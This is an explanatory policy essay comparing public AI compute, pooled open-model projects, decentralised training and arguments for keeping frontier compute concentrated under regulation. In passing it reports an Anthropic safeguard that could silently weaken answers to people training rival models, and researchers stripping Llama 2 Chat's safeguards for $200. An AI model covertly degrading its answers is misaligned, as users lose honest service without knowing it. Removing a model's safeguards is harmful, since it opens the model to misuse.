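Credits are the quickest option to set up. The pilot of the US research programme NAIRR relies largely on them, with companies donating much of the compute. Sitaraman and Parek (2025) compare nine governments' approaches in *The Global Rise of Public AI* and warn that credit schemes can strengthen the dominant companies and leave officials with less expertise of their own. AI Now made the same criticism of NAIRR in 2021, according to Ramzanali (2026) in *After the AI Crash*. Researchers at Stanford argued that credits might be a necessary start, but that the programme should go on to build public machines. A scheme can also look more public than it is. India's government has arranged access to more than 18,000 GPUs,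 but the ten companies that bid to supply them keep ownership and offer discounts for an initial three years.

Japan's ABCI system is publicly owned and open to companies as well as public researchers. Owning the machines removes dependence on a cloud company but not on a chip designer. To reduce dependence on any one chip designer, British planners chose Intel's GPUs for Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge. They did so because software written for Nvidia's CUDA platform is hard to move to other chips, whereas Intel's open-source alternative can run on chips from several makers. It was unclear in 2025 whether the choice would make Dawn less competitive.

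New public machines would need scarce chips. In a paper summarised on the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page, Joel Dodge proposes that the US president obtain them under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government priority over industrial supplies. This would take chips from other buyers without increasing the total supply. Ramzanali suggests waiting for a financial crash, when national laboratories and state clusters could buy bankrupt companies' data centres cheaply. He wrote in March 2026, when OpenAI's latest full-year revenue was $13 billion and Anthropic's was $4 billion. Both companies' revenues have since risen steeply, and compute has become more expensive to rent. A crash may still happen, but a government that wants machines soon cannot rely on one.

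A public developer would produce models itself. Early examples are AuroraGPT, the US Department of Energy's research assistant, and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models. On a much larger scale, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two labs if investors lose faith in them. It would then run their research like a national laboratory and their data centres like a public utility. This is the only design that would give voters some control over how a leading model behaves, but it is also the most expensive and the hardest to staff.

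Governments can regulate the AI supply chain without funding public compute. Sitaraman and Pascal propose barring companies from owning several layers of the chain, requiring them to serve all customers on equal terms, and restricting foreign ownership. A later proposal from the Accelerator applies the equal-terms rule to the labs. Its main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that lost access to Anthropic's Claude models after reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy it. According to Vanderbilt Law School, the rule would forbid unreasonable differences in access, speed, cost or quality between similar customers. It would protect start-ups that can pay for access but wouldn't help universities that lack the money.

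### Who would build and run it

Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to hire many AI specialists, who they think would be cheaper than consultants and more committed to public goals. Lockwood considers this the worst mistake in the paper. He says affordable AI specialists do not exist because companies pay them so well, and a government would have to pay some of them more than the president earns. It would also have to offer a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people, or those it trained would leave for industry. *The government has no business in AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, adds that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished.

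The replies to this are weak. Sitaraman and Pascal say their plan aims partly to rebuild the government's technical workforce, and cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as proof that this is possible. Harvard's Ash Center recommends recruiting and training more technical civil servants. Neither explains how the government would match the labs' pay. Schneier and Sanders would put the staff of the nationalised labs on civil service pay and let anyone who objects leave. But they also say that the labs' value lies in their talented scientists and engineers, so a mass departure would defeat the purpose of nationalising them. Their plan depends on a crash that lowers pay across the industry.

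The staffing objection therefore holds against a public developer that tries to match the frontier labs. It is less serious for publicly owned machines, since government laboratories have run large supercomputers for decades. It hardly applies to credits. Lockwood, however, doubts that even the government laboratories can run AI systems reliably. In 2024 he said he would like to see one of the government's top supercomputers train a trillion-parameter model to completion, rather than run a few steps for a research paper.

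Lockwood also says Sitaraman and Pascal overlook how public supercomputing works. The Department of Energy pays a contractor, UT-Battelle, to run Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and companies such as IBM and HPE build machines for laboratories like it. Lockwood thinks bringing this work into the civil service would make it slower. He is right that public compute does not require public employees. But his example supports public ownership, because the government can replace the contractor who runs a machine it owns, which it cannot do with a commercial cloud. Sitaraman's colleague Ramzanali now assumes such an arrangement, since the national laboratories would be among the buyers of the cut-price data centres he proposes.

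Contractors can also soften the effects of political deadlock. When Congress failed to pass a budget during Lockwood's time at a government laboratory, the contractor that employed him kept paying him. The machines are harder to protect. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, a cluster of 10,000 H100s that sits idle for a week wastes $2.5 million to $5 million of computing time. To avoid this, a government would have to guarantee funding for several years.

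### Railways and coal

Sitaraman and Pascal use railway history to explain why they would split up the supply chain. American law once barred railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal mines. A railway with its own mine could have charged rival mines so much for transport that they went out of business. Sitaraman and Pascal see the same danger when one company designs chips, rents out data centres and develops models.

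Google has a conflict of interest because it rents chips to Anthropic while its own lab, DeepMind, competes with Anthropic for customers. Lockwood says the analogy with railways and coal fails because each of those is useful on its own, while a data centre is useless without GPUs and a GPU is useless without a model. But that dependence does not remove the conflict. If anything, a company that cannot work without its rival's chips is more exposed than a mine that could send its coal by barge.

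Cloud companies have shown little sign so far of using this power to shut out rival labs, and Google has even invested in Anthropic. Separation would also end the cost advantage DeepMind gets from Google's own chips. The Windsurf case is better evidence of harm, and an equal-terms rule would deal with it without breaking up any company.

Lockwood's stronger argument is that AI companies could move to a country with lighter rules, whereas a water company cannot leave its customers. They could not move quickly, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and new data centres take years to build. The threat of moving matters more for smaller countries, which have less to offer the companies to stay.

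### Misuse by the state

Public ownership moves some power from companies to governments, which have abused such power before. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that US agencies spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight, and argue that courts, Congress and the press can hold a public body to account more easily than a private company. They also claim that public AI would be free of conflicts of interest. Lockwood calls this absurd, given how American politicians finance their campaigns, and he is right, because officials also have private interests.

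The Washington Examiner article raises the question of what information a government model would give people. Its designers would have to decide which sources to trust, and each new administration could change those decisions. The AI researcher Gary Marcus likes the idea of turning the labs into national laboratories open to all accredited scientists, but fears that the present US administration would use their data for mass surveillance.

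The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports both this fear and the argument about dependence. Anthropic could object to surveillance because it was a private company with other customers. The staff of a government lab could resign, but they could not keep the model from the officials who own it. But a government without its own lab can still misuse AI if another supplier is willing to help.

The danger depends on what officials control. Through credits they can favour some research projects over others, but through a public developer they can shape the model itself, so a public developer most needs independent governance. Oversight can fail, as in the United Arab Emirates, where members of the royal families invest in AI companies and also head the agencies that regulate them. Sitaraman and Parek note that this makes it hard to tell public benefit from private gain. Officials have less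 control over New York's Empire AI, because the state provides money while researchers at partner universities guide the technical decisions. The state could still cut off the money if it disliked the research.

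## The case for pooled compute and fully open models

Pooling compute to build fully open models, in a project that no government owned, would avoid some of these dangers. One backer is Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, who is spending $100 million of his own money on the idea through a nonprofit, the Laude Institute. According to Heath (2026), in *The fight to keep AI research in the open*, Konwinski expects that without a counterweight, two or three companies will own AI and everyone else will rent it, which he calls "feudalism with better branding".

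### A research commons

On 30 June 2026, the Laude Institute held Open Frontier, a one-day meeting of researchers, executives and academics in San Francisco. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) reported that attendees repeatedly discussed the concentration of talent, compute and data in a few closed labs. Konwinski published an essay the next day, partly in response to an Anthropic safeguard that could silently weaken answers to people training rival models.

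In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and that restricting access can therefore seem reasonable. But restriction also lets a few companies decide who may do frontier research and on what. Konwinski thinks this makes AI less safe, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants a "research commons" with frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies.

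His main precedent is the internet. Telecoms and computing companies had strong reasons to close it, but people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee built protocols that anyone could use. The comparison suits technical standards better than models, because a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while each new generation of models needs another expensive training run. The US government also paid for much of the early internet, so the internet is not evidence that a commons can manage without the state.

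Konwinski concedes that a commons would never match the largest labs' budgets. He hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards new architectures and safety techniques that the labs overlook. But his $100 million would cover only about one day of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

In *The World Is Something We Make* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht credits much of the progress in AI to researchers who shared their code, data and benchmarks, so that anyone could repeat a result and try to beat it. He traces the practice to work on digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s. One of his examples is protein structure prediction, which led to a Nobel Prize. But Google DeepMind won that prize using corporate compute, so the example supports shared data and benchmarks more than shared compute.

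### Splitting the bill

A company that gives away its best model loses the chance to sell it. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects this to end most free releases of models near the frontier. Meta has already shifted its focus away from its open-weight Llama models, and he doubts that Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai can keep paying for larger training runs. Companies will still release small models, because these help attract customers without competing with their best products.

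Meanwhile, more businesses are coming to depend on open-weight models and will want a secure supply. Few can spend billions of dollars on training one, but Lambert thinks many would pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough others joined:

fee per member = cost of the model ÷ number of members

For a model costing $2 billion, ten members would pay $200 million each and fifty would pay $40 million each. If ten of the fifty left, the rest would have to pay $50 million each.

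A company outside the consortium could download the same model for free on the day of its release, so joining makes commercial sense only if the benefits reserved for members are worth the fee. Lambert suggests giving members a say in development, such as the choice of model sizes, and early access so that they can build their own tools first. Those benefits might justify $40 million for a large software company, but $200 million is harder to justify. A company might also pay because it feared that the project would fail without it, but every company would have the same reason to wait for others to pay.

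For now, Nvidia is paying most of the cost. Lambert describes the Nemotron Coalition as Nvidia's attempt to start such a consortium with its own money. Nvidia benefits when more organisations train and run models, because most of them buy its chips. According to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), its Nemotron models come with much, but not all, of their training data.

Lambert's Interconnects post gives three reasons why Nvidia might stop releasing open models. Nemotron could start to compete with Nvidia's biggest customers. Those customers could switch to their own chips, which would cut the profits that pay for the models. Or the models could become so good that Nvidia kept them for itself. The shift to other chips has partly begun, since Google and Anthropic already use Google's TPUs.

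### ATOM's target and Marin's results

In August 2025 the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, called for several clusters, each with at least 10,000 H100-class chips. Its paper *Towards fully open models for US research & industry* estimates that a lab needs this many chips, and a staff of fifty to a few hundred, to run experiments while training a large model. At the H100's release price, the chips for one cluster would cost $340 million. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 174 times as much compute as one such cluster.

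The campaign's signatories include the heads of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and of the Allen Institute for AI. Their chief concern is China, where at least five labs had open models that matched or beat the best American open model. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) also supports calls for more open models from the United States. A campaign based on national rivalry may win money from Congress more easily than Konwinski's commons could, but it gives foreign universities little reason to contribute.

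Marin, which Percy Liang and David Hall started at Stanford in 2024, is a much smaller project. Its engineers now work for Open Athena, a nonprofit, and their number grew from one to ten in about a year, according to Hall (2026) in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. They publish their code, data choices and failed experiments while a model is still training. Few developers publish this much even after release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

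In August 2026 the team began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the main stage of training, on 18 trillion tokens, finished on 5 November. The team planned to use about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations on eleven Nvidia systems of 72 chips each, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Those 792 chips are equivalent to roughly 1,800 H100s, less than a fifth of one ATOM cluster. The run took eight or nine times as much computation as GPT-3 and about 1/185 as much as Grok 4.

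A team with so little compute does not have enough to repeat a failed run. Marin's engineers first trained four small models, using about 1% of the planned computation, and measured how performance improved with size. They also found an instability in these trials and corrected it before the main run. They then published a prediction of the large model's score. In an earlier set of models, the same approach predicted the performance of runs 300 times larger to within 0.2%, according to Hall. Such predictions let a small team reject bad designs using little compute, and other groups can use them too because they are public.

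Marin is weaker at the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Marin's 67-billion-parameter model, Snowball, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Little good public data exists for reinforcement learning, and rival companies buy theirs privately from brokers. For the main stage of training, Marin starts with 152 open datasets, but *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that a handful of labs produced most of the text. If those labs closed or became secretive, the project would struggle to find new material.

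Marin also relies on donated compute. It trained its earlier models on chips that Google donated, and the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, provided the compute for the 535-billion-parameter run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin publishes independently of the closed labs, but it could not train at this scale without donors who profit from the AI industry.

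### Training over the internet

A project without a large data centre could combine machines in many places. The obstacle is the slow connection between them, because in ordinary training the machines exchange corrections after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits a second:

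2 × (6.71 × 10¹¹ parameters) × 32 bits ÷ (6 × 10⁷ bits per second) ≈ 8 days per step

The run took about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would last some 5,000 years.

Decentralised training avoids this by exchanging much less, much less often. Most large projects use a version of the following procedure:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own portion of the training text.
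2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps.
3. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its update.
4. It compresses the update by sending only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits. It saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next update.
5. The sites download one another's updates and apply the average, so that they all hold identical copies again:

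new parameters = old parameters − *α* × average of the compressed updates

The number *α* sets how far the shared model moves each round. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, let sites train separately for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality.

The company Covenant AI used this procedure to train a model with 72 billion parameters, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe. Each site trained alone for 30 steps. From every block of 4,096 changes it sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position:

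(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The updates were therefore 146 times smaller than uncompressed ones. Because the sites also exchanged them 30 times less often, total traffic fell about 4,400-fold. Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

Anyone could join this run without approval, and some participants might have copied others' work or sent junk, so a program tested whether each participant's update improved the model on the text assigned to that participant. If the update helped more on random text than on the assigned text, the program lowered the participant's score. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with about 17 in an average round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, far more than a hobbyist could afford.

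Pluralis Research found a way to include ordinary computers. In its training run, each machine held only some layers of the model and passed its results to machines holding the next layers. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre. No participant ever had the whole model, so a network like this can be open to contributors without giving anyone a model to download.

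The table compares these runs with Marin's and Grok 4's. The figures for the three internet runs come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience (2025) | Internet, approved sites | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as many |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times as many |
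| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | Internet, mostly consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times as many |
| Marin 535B (November 2026) | Data centre | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 185 times as many |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Data centre | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on almost twice as much text. That is a good result for the method, but Llama 2 came out in 2023, nearly three years earlier, and Covenant-72B's results on the other tests were mixed. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give with four options per question.

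Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in five or six years. The 2026 runs in the table do not continue the decentralised trend, since neither is larger than the range Epoch AI had already recorded in 2025.

Whether the trend resumes depends mostly on how many chips people contribute. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, was the largest volunteer computing project. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, seven times as many as Marin's run but a twenty-fifth as many as Grok 4's. The machines that maintain the Bitcoin currency are worth about $30 billion, enough to build a site that could train a frontier model, but their owners earn money from them. A volunteer project is therefore unlikely to catch up, and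 a paid one would have to outbid the labs for chips.

Adding sites also wastes computation, because copies of a model that train separately drift in different directions. Training across eight sites is equivalent to using 1.5 times less compute, according to research that Epoch AI cites. Eight universities that linked equal clusters would therefore get about five clusters' worth of useful work. If the loss kept rising at that rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre. Pooling therefore works much better for a few large clusters than for thousands of home computers.

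### Who would decide what to train

Someone would still have to choose what to train on the pooled chips. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) approaches this problem through the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed. It defines an AI project as commons-governed if a defined community sets its own rules for who may use a shared resource, who contributes and who benefits.

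His taxonomy combines five resources (data, compute, models, knowledge and energy) with eight principles that Ostrom found in long-lasting commons. These include clear membership, monitoring, and penalties that increase with the offence. The most relevant principle here is that most people affected by the rules can help change them. This separates a commons from a company, whose owners set the rules, and from regulation, where the rules come from the law.

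The projects in this section only partly meet that standard. Lambert's consortium would give a say to the companies that paid. Anyone can follow and discuss Marin's work online, but its engineers work for Open Athena, and its donors determine how much compute it has. At the Laude Institute, a committee picks eight teams for grants of $250,000, and the teams then compete for $10 million. The scientist Joe Bak-Coleman complains in *Oh Laude-y!* (2026) that the programme favours topics that suit the technology industry. The programme also receives $17.25 million from the US National Science Foundation, so a private committee is partly spending public money. The US government's NAIRR does no better by Ostrom's standard, because administrators decide which researchers get compute.

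Networks that anyone can join also have trouble with governance. Covenant AI had rewarded its contributors through the blockchain network Bittensor, but left in April 2026 after a dispute about how the network was run, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a far larger model on Bittensor without the team that built the first one. Garrido-Merchán warns that when votes depend on how many digital tokens a person has, the richest holders can take control.

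He also argues that a commons lasts only if it covers several resources. If universities pool their chips but a company keeps the resulting model, the company gains most of the power. The logic is sound, but he has little evidence on how long such projects survive. He rates them by his own judgement, and his best example is BLOOM, a 2022 open model with 176 billion parameters that a temporary research workshop built on a public supercomputer.

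### Secrecy, committees and thin budgets

Members of a consortium might contribute money while keeping their best methods to themselves. A commenter on Lambert's Interconnects post predicted this, and open developers already do it to some extent. EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* (2026) reports that builders of open models, at a meeting in Lausanne in early 2026, said much of what they needed from one another, including failed experiments, circulated only in private channels or internal documents. Universities make this worse by rewarding published papers over engineering.

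Secrecy would do less harm if the consortium hired its own engineers and asked members only for money or chips. Marin's staff have no product to protect, so they can publish what they learn. Missing know-how would still be a disadvantage, but the study of "secret sauce" found that it matters much less than compute at the frontier. A consortium with enough chips could probably rediscover some of its members' secrets, but sharing more could not make up for a lack of chips.

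Lambert's own instinct is that a consortium would lack focus and fail, because training a model requires one team to fit every part together, while a committee tries to please everyone. He still thinks economic pressure will eventually force companies to try one. Some participants in Lausanne wanted a small core team to make the technical decisions, while others wanted many groups to experiment in parallel.

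Marin and Covenant-72B both suggest that the core team is necessary. In each case, a small group designed the model while outsiders supplied chips, data or criticism. This solves the problem of focus but departs from Ostrom's principle, because the people who contribute to the project or depend on it do not control it. As a workable compromise, members might choose a model's purpose and size, then leave the engineers alone until it is finished.

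Splitting the budget among many projects is unlikely to produce a frontier model. The ATOM Project makes this argument, and considers broad programmes such as NAIRR useful for access but not enough to produce leading models. Under the usual scaling rule, developers increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, so the best model size grows with the square root of compute. Ten teams that split a budget equally could each train a model about a third as large as the one they could train together. One of Laude's $250,000 grants would buy at most 167,000 H100-hours, too few to train even GPT-3.

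The ATOM Project nevertheless wants several large labs rather than one, so that a single failure doesn't end the effort and the teams can learn from one another. This works only if each lab gets a full cluster. Some participants in Lausanne proposed an international coalition, a "NATO of AI", whose members would share compute where it made sense but keep developing their own models. The members would have to decide whose model got most of the chips.

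## The case for keeping frontier compute in few hands

Each new group that can train a leading model could build a dangerous one, have it stolen or publish it. The people who worry most about such models therefore see advantages in the present concentration. Some want governments to regulate the few existing labs, while others want to merge the largest training projects into one under public control.

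Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for regulation in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The nineteen authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and five people who then worked at OpenAI. They argue that frontier AI depends on large machines from a handful of suppliers, so governments can find and control it more easily than most software. They do not praise concentration, and they warn at length about centralised power.

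### Why compute is easier to regulate than software

A large cluster is hard to hide. One with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs building permits and a site as big as several football fields. Satellites can spot most such sites, but a determined government could still build one underground, and satellite photographs don't show what the chips are doing.

The owner of a chip can also stop others from using it. Anyone who wants computing time has to buy chips or rent them, and a cloud company can disconnect a customer at once. Nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm in this way. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

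Regulators can write numerical rules for compute because chips can be counted and their speeds are known. No comparable measure exists for the skill of a lab's researchers. Outsiders can find the data centers but can't reliably count the chips inside, as Epoch AI's large overestimate of Amazon's chips showed. To get accurate totals, a government would have to require companies to report them.

Because so few companies make advanced chips, a register could track each chip from the factory to the data centre. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59.

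Most regulation deals with products after they go on sale. Sastry and colleagues think that would be too late for the most dangerous models. Running a copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it did, so regulators could not find every copy. The harm can also spread beyond where the model is used, because someone who designs a virus with its help can pass the design to anyone.

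### From reporting to licences

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first American attempt to regulate AI in this way. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and about data centres that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the second threshold works out as:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips

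At 35% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. Grok 4 took about five times as much computation as the threshold for training runs. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model took about a thirty-seventh of that threshold, and each cluster that the ATOM Project wants would have a tenth of the chips needed to reach the threshold for data centres. Rules like these would therefore affect almost no academic or pooled projects. If a public project did reach the frontier, its cluster would be as easy to find and inspect as a company's. The argument from oversight is therefore no reason to deny universities compute, although it counts against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since nobody can track the copies.

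Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who also helped write the earlier paper, describes how reporting could gradually turn into licensing:

1. A developer tells the government about a planned frontier run. Later, it must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually it needs approval before it can start.
2. The developer meets set standards for digital security, physical security and the vetting of staff.
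3. Data centre owners send auditors anonymised reports on how customers use their chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run.
4. Independent testers examine the finished model, and the regulator can delay its release.

A company that refused would lose the right to gather large numbers of advanced chips. This penalty would work only if regulators could trace the chips and stop suppliers from providing more.

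Chipmakers could also build enforcement into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that connect at full speed only to a limited number of approved chips, and chips that stop working unless a regulator renews a digital licence. They also describe a design that would start a training run only after several parties approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They call these ideas highly speculative and point out that hackers could exploit a remote off switch.

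They also describe a "compute reserve", through which governments would buy most new AI chips at market prices and decide when to release them. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast, the reserve might fill only half of each order and hold the rest for six months. That would probably make chips more expensive, which would hurt universities before it hurt the labs.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Developers need less of it every year to reach a given level of ability, so old thresholds become less reliable. Specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale, so the executive order set a threshold of only 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences. Developers could eventually hide a large training run by spreading it over the internet across many small sites, but this is a minor problem for now because such runs are still far smaller than those at the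 frontier.

The larger weakness is political, because concentration makes the labs easier to supervise but doesn't ensure that Congress will pass a law to supervise them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended its reporting duties while the labs' data centres kept growing. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators in September wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove some existing oversight. By then, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate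 or promote the industry (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

A regulator with these powers would also create risks. Its records would show which companies had the most compute and what they were training, so spies would want them. Large companies might also persuade it to write rules that kept competitors out. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware and small clusters alone. This would exempt nearly all chips, since they estimate that data centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of those produced in 2022.

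### Fewer places to steal from

Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, but the result is a file. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Marin's largest model take up about 1.1 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. Someone who stole a similar file from a closed lab would avoid the whole cost of training and could also remove the model's safeguards. Researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200, despite Meta's work on making the model safe.

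Belfield uses a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a hostile state requires the fourth or fifth. At government sites with comparable security, staff may have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and answer questions about their finances and relationships. Many also need citizenship. A lab that adopted such rules alone would lose researchers to its rivals and slow its own work, so Belfield expects companies to adopt them only if the government requires all of them to.

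This makes protecting many labs much harder than protecting a few. Suppose that each of *n* developers has the same independent chance *p* of losing its best model to thieves in a given year:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each developer has a 5% chance of a security breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 10% with two developers and 40% with ten. These figures are only illustrative, and assuming the same chance for each developer favours concentration, because spies who now divide their efforts among ten labs could focus on one. The Manhattan Project was a single, strictly secret programme, but several Soviet spies worked inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom Belfield names as perhaps the most important.

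There can also be many copies of a model even when there are few developers. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but still offered it through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service. The security argument is therefore stronger for a guarded government site than for today's labs, which depend on many data centres and on one another's suppliers.

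### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and often worked out how to exploit them.

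Such a model can help attackers break into systems or help software makers repair them, so Anthropic tried to give the software makers a head start. It shared the model with eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

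Some independent observers agreed with the decision. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given attackers ways into essentially all the world's software. Epoch AI's more cautious *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them.

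Biological weapons were not the reason for the restriction. In the model's system card, which describes its testing and risks, Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of biological or chemical weapon would have stayed low even after a general release. For known weapons, it relied on programs that block dangerous requests. The case is therefore evidence about hacking, and the argument for restricting models with strong biological skills still depends on forecasts.

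The number of developers matters because a single release can undo everyone else's restraint. If ten labs have a model like Mythos and nine hold it back, attackers can still use the tenth lab's. An open-weight release would be the hardest to reverse, because the developer could not withdraw copies that others had downloaded. But the benefit of concentration also depends on which lab is ahead. Anthropic could give defenders time because it reached this level of skill before less cautious developers did. Even with only two labs, a careless one could have reached it first.

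The restriction was also short. On 9 June, about nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The general version, Fable 5, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reserved another version, Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, for a few trusted partners. In October it replaced the original scheme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. A closed developer can adjust access in this way as its safeguards improve, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can decide on access only once, when it releases the weights.

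No outside authority made Anthropic hold the model back, and its own policy on catastrophic risks did not require it to. Mowshowitz points out that the company could in theory have used the flaws itself. Anthropic gave protection first to its partners, including Amazon, Google and Broadcom, on which it depends for compute, while most of the world's software makers had to wait. The choice was defensible because flaws in widely used systems affect the most people, but it meant that a private company decided which organisations could defend themselves with the best available tool.

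### One project under public authority

Governments could take over such decisions by running frontier development themselves. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory that European countries built together because none could afford its accelerators alone. Members would pay for a very large cluster and share the models trained on it. They could let users send requests to a model, or give the weights to a licensed organisation in each country, which would need very strong security. The project might publish a model's weights once better models had overtaken it.

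Such a project could include rivals like the United States and China. Each could increase its contribution in step with the others, and the more it spent on the shared project, the less it would have left for a secret one. Members could also pause training if one of them raised a serious safety concern. Sastry and colleagues admit that nobody has agreed on how to govern such a body, which could become one of the most radical expansions of international power in history. In the worst case, an oppressive government could gain control of it.

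Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and leading companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks including China is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is too high. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and which gave allies different levels of access and technology depending on what they paid. That programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

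The partnership would start with a pilot project and order next-generation chips, since companies would already have bought the current generation. If the pilot went well, members would invest more and bring in the remaining frontier projects. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

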